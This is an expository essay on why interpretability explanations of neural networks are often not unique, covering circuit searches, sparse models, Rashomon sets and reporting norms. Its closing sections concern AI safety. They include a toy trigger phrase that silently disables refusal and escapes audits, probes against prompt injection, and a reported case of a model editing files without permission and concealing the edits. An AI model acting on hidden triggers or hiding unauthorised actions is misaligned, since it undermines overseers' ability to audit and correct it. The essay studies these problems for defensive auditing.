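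|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| A | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without interventions, three circuits are perfect. Choosing the smallest still leaves A and B tied. Exchanging the two nodes turns one circuit into the other and leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the nodes alike gives both circuits the same score. Choosing between them would require an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first alphabetically.

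With the interventions, only the circuit with both nodes is exact. But someone who had already kept only the smallest circuits would have discarded it. It is therefore safer to apply the richer tests first and use size only to choose among the circuits that pass.

Richer queries also helped narrow the candidates in earlier examples. One interchange intervention separates NOT A from B AND NOT A, and Edge Pruning's circuits overlapped more when they had to match GPT-2's full output.

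### Preferring shorter explanations

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose between them based on other qualities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations*. Besides simplicity, they value unification (accounting for many observations at once) and nomologicity (relying on general principles). They found that existing methods generally aim for accuracy but differ in how much they favor these other qualities.

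Such virtues either restrict the class of explanations or rank its members. They don't always leave only one explanation, as the tie between A and B shows. Méloux and colleagues also found 159 perfect mappings in one XOR network, all of them minimal.

Description length makes simplicity more precise by counting what one has to write down to state an explanation. The count depends on the language, however. Alice's and Bob's explanations of the hand-built XOR network are an example:

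| Language | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and NOT | 4 operations | 3 operations |
| Addition and subtraction, then one gate | 3 operations | 4 operations |

In the first language, Alice's formula needs one NOT, two ANDs and an OR, while Bob's needs one of each. In the second, Alice's needs two subtractions and an OR, while Bob's needs three additions or subtractions and an AND. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed length, so the choice of language matters less for very long explanations, but for a circuit this small it determines whose formula is shorter.

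### Training networks to be sparse

Training normally evaluates only a network's outputs, so its internal computation is partly arbitrary. Srinivas therefore suggests adding constraints during training in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, but leaves open which ones would work. L1 penalties were only weakly related to uniqueness in small Boolean networks.

A stricter constraint is to force most weights to be exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

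They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks while the rest of the model was held at its average activation. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head finds the mark and copies the type to the end of the string.

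Some of the explanations also led to correct predictions. A circuit for closing nested lists averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, and dense models of similar ability made it too.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they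 changed the sparse model's signal for which quotation mark to use and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to choose the other mark.

Gao and colleagues measured the size of the circuits but did not count how many would pass. Removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance, which is evidence against a separate circuit that could do the same job. Alternatives that overlap with the removed circuit remain possible, and in a few places the researchers merged nodes by hand because they seemed redundant.

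*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested legibility more directly by trying to explain one weight at a time. This worked for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. But a weight with a clear role could still belong to several competing circuits.

### Testing circuits on new inputs

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) came closer to testing uniqueness. Drori trained small sparse models on simple stories and searched for circuits for an easier version of IOI, in which "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him". The two people in the search prompts always had different genders, so two rules gave the right answer.

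| Prompt | Match the first person's gender | Use the opposite of the second person's gender |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" (Alex is male) | him | her |

Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough on the original prompts. When both people had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero, as the second rule would. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts and 0.89 on the original ones.

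Sparse weights therefore did not make the explanation unique, but one new kind of prompt was enough to separate the two algorithms. Drori concludes that the model must use the first rule. It might also use the second a little. If each rule adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of its preferred pronoun, the two averages imply that the first adds about 1.77 and the second about 0.32. A circuit that follows only the second rule would then contain a real but minor part of the mechanism.

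The same search could find a circuit for a nonsensical task, ending the sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This took about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". Circuit size is therefore somewhat informative, but a small circuit can still be a product of the search. Drori had set the left-out nodes to zero because this made the circuits smaller, and later suspected that using their average values would have been more faithful. With averages, even the choice between "he" and "she" required about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues did use averages, so the criticism may apply less to their circuits. Drori attributes the problem to the search method rather than to sparse training.

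### What the left-out parts are allowed to do

A comment on Drori's post describes how a search can exploit ablation by leaving out nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose four nodes add 1, 2, 4 and −4 to the right answer's lead, for a total of 3. Ablating the last two also leaves a lead of 3, so the first two pass as the circuit. But ablating only the third node would reduce the lead to −1. The commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, recommends letting an adversary choose which of the left-out nodes to ablate. Bushnaq and colleagues impose a similar requirement on the components that VPD finds.

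Hadad and colleagues proposed a different requirement. They let the left-out parts take any values $\alpha$ that they would have on some other input from a continuous range, and require that

$$\left\lVert f_C(x \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f_N(x) \right\rVert \le \delta$$

for all of these values, where $f_C$ and $f_N$ are the outputs of the circuit and the network and $\delta$ is the tolerance. Testing a sample of inputs can't establish this, so they join the network and the circuit into one larger network and use verification software to prove it. On image models, they found that even tiny perturbations could break circuits from the usual sampling-based searches.

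We can work out what these requirements do in two toy networks, the OR network above and the six-node XOR network from Hadad and colleagues' paper. In the XOR network, node 1 carries the answer, nodes 2 to 5 cancel in pairs, and node 6 is always 0. The table lists the circuits that always give the right output and contain no smaller circuit that does.

| Left-out nodes | OR network | Six-node XOR network |
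|---|---|---|
| All set to 0 | A; B | Node 1; four pairs of nodes |
| All take their values from one other input | A and B together | Node 1; four pairs of nodes |
| Each one set to 0 or left running | A; B | Nodes 1–5 together |
| Each one takes its value from a different input | A and B together | Nodes 1–5 together |

Hadad and colleagues' requirement, in the second row, leaves a single circuit in the OR network but not in the XOR network, because nodes that cancel on one input also cancel on any other. The adversary's choices, in the third row, leave a single circuit in the XOR network but not in the OR network. Only the last requirement leaves a single circuit in both.

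That circuit is also larger than the ones that pass the weaker tests. Choosing the smallest circuit in the first row gives node 1, while the last row gives five nodes, so two reasonable requirements can each lead to a unique but different answer. The five-node circuit includes everything that can affect the output, which is what someone needs to predict the effects of damage. In a language model, this could be most of the network. Researchers would then have to allow small errors, which may let several circuits pass again.

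### Limiting the mapping

The class of explanations also grows if researchers allow more complicated mappings between activations and variables. With no limit on the mappings, almost any algorithm fits. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached an IIA of 100% on IOI in language models with random weights, because the mapping was complicated enough to perform the computation that the network did not.

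Allowing only linear mappings prevents this, but it may exclude a true explanation, because some networks seem to store information nonlinearly. Linearity also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Alice and Bob both define their variables by adding and subtracting activations, and both explanations pass.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. But their experiments suggest that complexity is worth measuring, because the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as the language models trained. A perfect score with a simple mapping is therefore better evidence than the same score with a complex one.

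### Rival algorithms for multiplying permutations

Two groups of researchers gave conflicting explanations of small networks trained to multiply permutations, and a third group tried to settle the dispute. A permutation rearranges a list, and multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such networks turn each permutation $x$ into a matrix $\rho(x)$, where $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. In their account, the network multiplies $\rho(x)$ by $\rho(y)$ and scores each candidate answer $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$, which is largest when $z$ is the right answer, $xy$.

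Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts permutations into cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move item 1 to position 5. A neuron can recognise whether a product of two permutations belongs to this set by using the fact that one permutation must first move item 1 to some intermediate position and the other must then move it from there to position 5.

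| Intermediate position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution if one permutation moves item 1 there | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution if the other moves this position to position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The contributions cancel only if the two positions match, which means the product moves item 1 to position 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of item and position, can identify any product. Stander and colleagues supported this account with causal interventions and rejected the matrix account.

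Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, asked what each explanation allows one to prove. A good explanation should provide a shortcut for checking the network. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and an explanation, and return an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Each program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and compares the right answer's lead in that network with the largest possible difference between the two networks' scores. Wherever the lead is larger, the real network must be right. A false explanation can't raise the guarantee above the true accuracy. Researchers call this a compact proof because the shortcut makes it shorter than a check of every input.

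Their own explanation combines elements of the other two. The matrices move a small set of vectors $\mathcal{B}$ onto one another, much as rotating a tetrahedron can swap its corners. Each circuit gives a candidate $z$ the score

$$-\sum_{b,\,b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top(b - b')\big]$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector. For the right answer, $\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})$ is the identity matrix, so $b^\top b'$ is largest when $b$ and $b'$ are the same. But the ReLU is then 0, so these terms don't lower the score. The score also depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so running the idealised network on one pair of permutations is enough to check all 14,400.

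Wu and colleagues tried the proofs on 100 networks.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | |
| Combined explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Combined explanation, the 55 networks without known departures from it | 91.7% | |

With the combined explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but could guarantee nothing for about half, so they claim to understand only about half of the networks. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

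Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step unexplained. The coset account is consistent with many weight settings, including some that would produce wrong answers, and a proof has to allow for the worst of them. Wu and colleagues also showed that a neuron's response to either input has the structure in their own account if and only if it fits both earlier descriptions. The two descriptions are therefore compatible, and they conflicted only because each was taken to be the whole algorithm.

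The combined explanation also has some of the unifying power that Ayonrinde and Jaburi value, because it explains why the networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another. The first kind needs 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and got results in the same direction. Passing those interventions is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account. An accuracy guarantee of 0% is also weak evidence against it, because a cleverer proof might have guaranteed more.

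A tight guarantee shows that an explanation captures enough of the network to account for its accuracy, but a different explanation might support an equally short proof. A Fields Institute talk, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, presented another unifying account. In this account, the apparently conflicting circuits all implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders.

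Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a gold standard for evaluating explanations (Jaburi also worked on the permutation networks). But they note that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

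## How should several surviving explanations be reported?

When several explanations of a network pass every available test, researchers have to decide what to publish. Papers on circuits usually present one, often whichever the search returned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class, or in practice a confidence set, as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval with its estimate. Researchers could also publish probabilities, the edges that most searches find, or a few surviving explanations chosen to be as different as possible.

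### Five circuits, five reports

Suppose a network has nine edges, labelled a to i. Exactly five circuits always reproduce its output and contain no smaller circuit that does. A researcher who doesn't know this runs an automatic search 20 times, each on a different random sample of prompts.

| Circuit | Edges | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 8 |
| 2 | a, b, d | 6 |
| 3 | a, b, e | 3 |
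| 4 | a, f, g | 3 |
| 5 | h, i | 0 |

The researcher could describe this network in five quite different ways.

| Type of report | What readers would learn | What they couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence class | The five circuits | Which of them the network uses |
| Confidence set after 100 prompts | The five circuits and perhaps a few more | Which ones more prompts would rule out |
| Posterior with equal priors | Each circuit has a probability of 20% | That the data did not favour any of the five |
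| Edges found in most runs | a and b | That a and b don't work alone, and that circuit 5 uses neither |
| Two rivals with no shared edges | Circuits 1 and 5, for example | That four of the five circuits use a |

Finding the full class requires testing all 512 subsets of the edges. That is easy here but impossible for GPT-2 small, which has 32,500 edges.

A confidence set contains every circuit that the data have not ruled out. A sixth circuit that fails on 1% of prompts has a 37% chance of passing 100 random prompts, so it might be in the set. Testing 1,000 prompts would almost certainly eliminate it, but the original five would remain no matter how many prompts the researcher tried.

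A Bayesian posterior gives each circuit $C$ a probability:

$$P(C \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid C)\,P(C)$$

Here $P(C)$ is the prior, the probability the researcher gives the circuit before seeing any data. The five circuits predict the data equally well, so the data can't change their relative probabilities. If the researcher considers only minimal circuits and halves the prior for every additional edge, circuit 5 gets 33% and the other four get 17% each. An edge's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the circuits that contain it. Edge a therefore gets 67% under this prior and 80% under equal priors.

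Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits from resampled prompts could serve as a first approximation to a posterior. In the example, this would give circuit 1 a probability of 40% and circuit 5 a probability of 0%, although both fit perfectly. These frequencies measure how often the search finds each circuit, not how likely the circuit is to be the right explanation. *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (2026), a paper on statistical experiments, warns of a similar error when researchers compute a posterior from only a subset of good models. Its method uses the subset as a starting point for exploring the rest.

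One can search for different rival circuits by penalising shared edges, as Chen and colleagues did, but circuits with different edges may make the same predictions. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) describes a study that instead looked for two well-fitting models whose predictions differed as much as possible. Doing this for circuits would identify an experiment that could eliminate one of them.

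### Rashomon sets

Statisticians have a similar problem when many models predict a dataset about equally well. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that shows four views of the same murder. A Rashomon set contains all the models that do nearly as well as the best one. Its members are normally different trained models, whereas the circuits in the example are different explanations of one network. The two problems can occur together. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set.

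Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list such a set completely for decision trees, which classify data by asking a series of yes/no questions. They score each tree $t$ by its error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each of its $H_t$ endpoints, and keep it if

$$\text{error}(t) + \lambda H_t \le (1 + \epsilon) \times \text{best score}$$

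We can apply this rule to the five circuits by counting edges instead of endpoints. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, circuit 5 scores 0.02 and the others each score 0.03. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the limit is 0.022 and only circuit 5 qualifies. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the limit is 0.03 and all five qualify, but so do seven versions of circuit 5 that each have one useless edge added. The number of surviving explanations therefore means little unless the researcher reports the tolerance and the penalty.

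With ten yes/no features and at most four levels of questions, there are over 9 × 10²⁰ possible decision trees. TreeFARMS, a program by Xin and colleagues, avoids checking them all by building trees one branch at a time. If the finished branches make too many mistakes for the tree to qualify, it discards every tree that starts with those branches. For one dataset on criminal reoffending, 10¹² trees qualified.

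Repeated searches found very little of these sets. On one dataset, TreeFARMS found 10⁸ good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a standard Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees, and methods that refit trees to random subsets of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees these other methods found weren't good enough to belong to the set. Repeated circuit searches may be just as incomplete, and researchers couldn't tell without a full list for comparison.

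The TreeFARMS shortcut does not carry over easily to circuits, because mistakes in a finished branch of a tree are permanent, while adding an edge can repair a circuit. In the example, a and b are useless until the search adds c, d or e. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that found almost all of the good trees with far less time and memory, but it is also for decision trees.

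Researchers can also summarise a set by a range. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting a variable's lowest and highest importance across all good models. In the five circuits, the importance of edge a ranges from 0% in circuit 5 to 100% in the other four. Readers learn more from this wide range than from an average of 80%. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), some methods can calculate such extremes without listing every member of the set, although its examples are for simpler models than neural networks.

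Another summary is the Rashomon ratio, which *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines as the share of all possible models that belong to the Rashomon set. In the XOR network, 85 of the 262,144 subsets are perfect circuits, a ratio of 0.03%. Perfect circuits are therefore rare, but the explanation is still far from unique.

A trained network may have many good explanations if the test they must pass is easy. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) expect large Rashomon sets when the classes are far apart, as with handwritten digits, where almost any method works. Many circuit tests are easy in this way, since a circuit only has to rank one name above another. Two other points in the paper suggest that a network would have few good explanations. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues associate large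 Rashomon sets with noisy data, and a trained network is a fixed function without noise. They also say that simpler approximations of such a function generally lose accuracy.

### Voting across repeated runs

Most work on uncertainty in circuits uses some kind of vote. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated a circuit search on a vision model and found that 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for the same class of image. *CIRCUS* (2026) varied the search settings and kept only the edges that appeared under every setting. On prompts for a Gemma and a Llama model, these circuits scored within two percentage points of the best single setting. But in the five-circuit example, edge *a* is the only one that appears in all 20 runs, and it doesn't work alone. A strict vote can therefore leave either a working circuit or a fragment of one, so the result needs testing like any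 other circuit.

Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and reporting how much the circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. The 20 runs in the example have an average overlap of 0.55, almost the same as the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues measured in language models.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) uses resampling to filter edges. It calculates each edge's importance on $\tau$ resampled sets of prompts and keeps the edge if the interval

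$$\mu_e \pm z\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies entirely on one side of a threshold, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the resampled scores. However, $\sigma_e$ already estimates the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of prompts. Dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval shrink whenever the researcher resamples more often, even though there are no new data. If $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are both 0.01, the 95% interval should run from about −0.01 to 0.03. With 100 resamples, the formula gives 0.008 to 0.012, so an edge whose effect might be zero looks well established.

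Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn a vote into a guarantee. They delete each example in the dataset with probability $p$, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. If more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include a component, it goes into the circuit. If more than $\tau$ leave it out, it stays out. Otherwise the method abstains, and the final circuit omits the component. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude a component would be the same for any dataset that differs by at most

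$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements. With $\tau$ at 0.95 and $p$ at 0.6, $r$ is 1. Raising $p$ to 0.99 increases $r$ to 59, but each search then sees only about 1% of the examples.

On IOI, the certified circuits reached perfect accuracy with 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, while the ordinary search needed 30%. The results for images are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits reached 94% accuracy, while the full network reached only 7%. A circuit that does so much better than its network is unlikely to be a faithful account of it. Anani and colleagues also tested the circuit for each class only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

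The guarantee covers the behaviour of the search, not whether the explanation is true. If the 20 runs in the example are typical, a threshold of 0.95 would include a, exclude h and i, and leave the rest undecided. These decisions could be perfectly stable even though circuit 5 consists of h and i. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account. The guarantee from Hadad and colleagues instead covers whether a given circuit still matches the network when the inputs change.

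Searches can also agree because they share a flawed score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and constructed pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well. Searches guided by that score could all return the worse circuit, and a confidence set based on it could include the wrong circuits.

### Stating the assumptions

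Researchers who can't list the alternatives can at least state what they assumed in order to rule them out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a norm modelled on economics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another normally explain why their data support that conclusion. It would require authors to do five things:

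1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about associations.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the cause, if the claim is causal.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

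For a circuit found by swapping activations, the assumptions might be that the circuit includes every pathway for the behaviour and that the swap doesn't activate a dormant pathway. A high faithfulness score does not establish either assumption.

Lin and Liu audited a non-random sample of ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three did so partly. A second audit of 30 papers also found no sections on identification assumptions, but it adds little evidence because its two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text.

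Lin and Liu also criticize the IOI paper too harshly when they say it never engaged with parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and designed their completeness test to detect missing pathways. But they did not list the absence of other pathways as an assumption. A numbered list of assumptions would have made it easier to see which part of their claim the failed test affected.

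Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become a formality, with researchers copying the same assumptions from paper to paper. This is why the requirement to test those assumptions or name a possible counterexample matters most.

### A rule for accepting a claim

Mahale proposes a numerical rule for claims that companies file with regulators. The company lists every analysis that a competent analyst could defend and publishes a fixed program that turns each resulting circuit into a claim. It may file a claim only if

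$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $N$ is the number of analyses that produce a claim, $n_c$ the number that produce claim $c$, and $\alpha$ a tolerance stated in advance. Tolerances of 20%, 10% and 5% require shares of 80%, 90% and 95%. In Mahale's study of IOI in GPT-2 small, the most common claim had a share of 41.1%. Even a much vaguer statement with only two possible versions reached just 72.9%.

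One practical advantage of the rule is that regulators don't have to decide which analysis is right. It is also less strict than it looks. If one claim has a share of 80% and the other analyses all agree on a single alternative, two analysts who choose their methods at random will still disagree 32% of the time. At 95%, they will disagree almost 10% of the time.

The share also depends on how the company draws up its list, because adding ten variants of a favoured method counts that method ten more times. Mahale would require a citation for every option, which limits this but doesn't prevent it. The company could also make the claim so vague that every analysis supports it.

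A company could also pass by considering only large circuits. In Mahale's study, all circuits with at least 5,000 edges led to the same claim, which would give the company a share of 100%. But random circuits of that size also agreed with one another completely, because each of them touched all 156 attention heads and MLPs. A regulator who saw only the first figure would take it as strong evidence about the model, so the company should also have to report the share for random circuits of the same size.

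## Which safety claims survive when several explanations fit?

Safety claims differ in how much they depend on there being a single explanation, and we can rely on some of them while researchers still disagree about how the model works. Mahale's rule doesn't account for this difference, because it requires the same level of agreement for every claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What has to be true |
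|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Editing this direction changes refusal on these prompts" | Every surviving explanation implies it |
| Absence | "The model has no mechanism for deception" or "This edit removes the capability" | The list of mechanisms is complete |
| Prediction | "This monitor catches most attacks" | The monitor's signal keeps tracking the behaviour on the inputs it will meet |

Alice and Bob disagree about which gates their XOR network uses, but both explanations imply that without h₃ the network would return 1 when both inputs are 1. Anyone who only needs to know that doesn't have to choose between them. In a language model, researchers have usually found only a few of the explanations that fit, so they can't be sure that the others imply the same thing. It is safer to rely on a measured effect, because an explanation that contradicted the measurement wouldn't fit.

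A claim that a network lacks some mechanism requires a complete explanation of the network, but that explanation need not be unique. Alice and Bob both account for all three hidden neurons, so their disagreement is no reason to suspect a further mechanism. Two circuits that each leave out most of a language model are more worrying, even if they agree.

Enumerative safety is the idea of listing every type of feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous. In *Charbel-Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a debate between two researchers, Charbel objects that this procedure is "very poorly specified". Later work on sparse autoencoders found that the list of features depends on the dictionary size and even on the random seed, which supports his objection.

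A monitor can be useful without an explanation of how the model works. Many monitors are probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. If a probe reliably gives a warning before the model does something harmful, it doesn't matter whether the model itself uses the direction that the probe reads. It may matter later, if the inputs change and that direction no longer predicts the harmful behavior.

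### Three claims about refusal

Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chat model that refuses harmful requests. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they distinguish three levels of causal claim: association, intervention and counterfactual.

Suppose researchers label prompts by whether the model refused, and find that the activations $h$ of some layer help predict refusal $y$, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. Refusal is then decodable from the layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the model could affect both $h$ and $y$. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent words, and that detection might change $h$ but trigger the refusal by another route.

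The researchers could then replace the activations with a fixed value $\tilde h$ and compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. If the refusal rate changes, they know that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. But another pathway might have the same effect, so this doesn't show that they have found the only refusal mechanism. The result also might not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

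A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak worked. The claim holds for that run of the model and doesn't automatically extend to other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it, but researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else held fixed. A safety team would probably ask a harder question, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer it, the team has to decide which activations stand for "recognised as harmful", and two mappings that pass the same tests could give different answers.

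Published papers often blur these levels. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure is rough because it depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely.

### A pathway that the audit never activates

Imagine a small network with two hidden units. The harm unit is 1 if a request is harmful, and the trigger unit is 1 if the prompt contains a certain phrase. The network refuses when the harm unit minus the trigger unit is greater than 1/2. Auditors who don't know about the phrase conclude that the network refuses whenever a request is harmful.

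| Prompt | Harm unit | Trigger unit | Network | Auditors' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no phrase | 0 | 0 | answers | answers |
| Harmful, no phrase | 1 | 0 | refuses | refuses |
| Harmless, with phrase | 0 | 1 | answers | answers |
| Harmful, with phrase | 1 | 1 | answers | refuses |

If none of the audit prompts contains the phrase, the auditors see only the first two rows. Their circuit, which contains only the harm unit, then passes every test. The trigger unit is always 0 on these prompts, so setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another audit prompt changes nothing. Every interchange intervention gives the predicted answer. A preference for small circuits would count against the correct explanation, because it includes an extra unit that seems to do nothing.

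More prompts help only if some of them contain the phrase. If it occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. A service that handles 10 million prompts a day would receive it about ten times daily.

In this network the auditors could set the trigger unit to 1 and observe the output. In a large model this test would also raise false alarms, because many components are silent on any given set of prompts, and forcing them to unusual values can activate pathways that no real input would use. Proofs that cover every input, like those for the small permutation networks, would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to get informative ones for large models.

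Claims that an edit removes a capability can fail for the same reason. Suppose a model explains a dangerous procedure through one pathway when asked in English and another when asked in French. An edit that deletes only the first pathway will look successful in English tests but leave the French one intact. Self-repair could also restore part of the capability in English. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

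### How Anthropic uses internal evidence

Anthropic's safety documents from 2026 contain claims of all these kinds. The plainest are about monitors, such as the probes Anthropic uses to detect prompt injection attacks. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The probes check this material and flag likely attacks before the model acts. The system card published with Claude Fable 5.1 reports how well the probes worked against an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

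| Claude Fable 5.1 | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and Anthropic can claim this without a theory of how the model works. The attacker still got through in almost half of the scenarios, so Anthropic can't claim that attacks never succeed. The attacker had also trained against earlier Claude models and did not adapt to this one, so the figures are weaker evidence about an attacker who learns to evade the probes.

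Other claims concern what a model represented while it acted. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and then tried to hide it. In one case the model edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the version history. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, the system card reports that features associated with "concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active at the time. The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and researchers used gradients to estimate which ones mattered (the web page *White-Box Interpretability* describes the method). In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic goes further and says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive.

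The finding that the model concealed its actions is secure, because the hidden edits happened whatever the features mean. The claim about awareness depends on the feature labels. A "concealment" feature might respond to any command that hides a change, including a permitted one. Having the model make the same edits with permission would test this. So would repeating the analysis with an autoencoder trained from another seed, which might divide the same activations differently.

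Claims about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, need more support. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model. According to the post, 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises the system card for offering little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

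The claim that awareness shaped a choice is causal, and the model might have made the same choice for another reason, such as a general preference for caution. The direct test is to suppress the awareness and see whether the choice changes.

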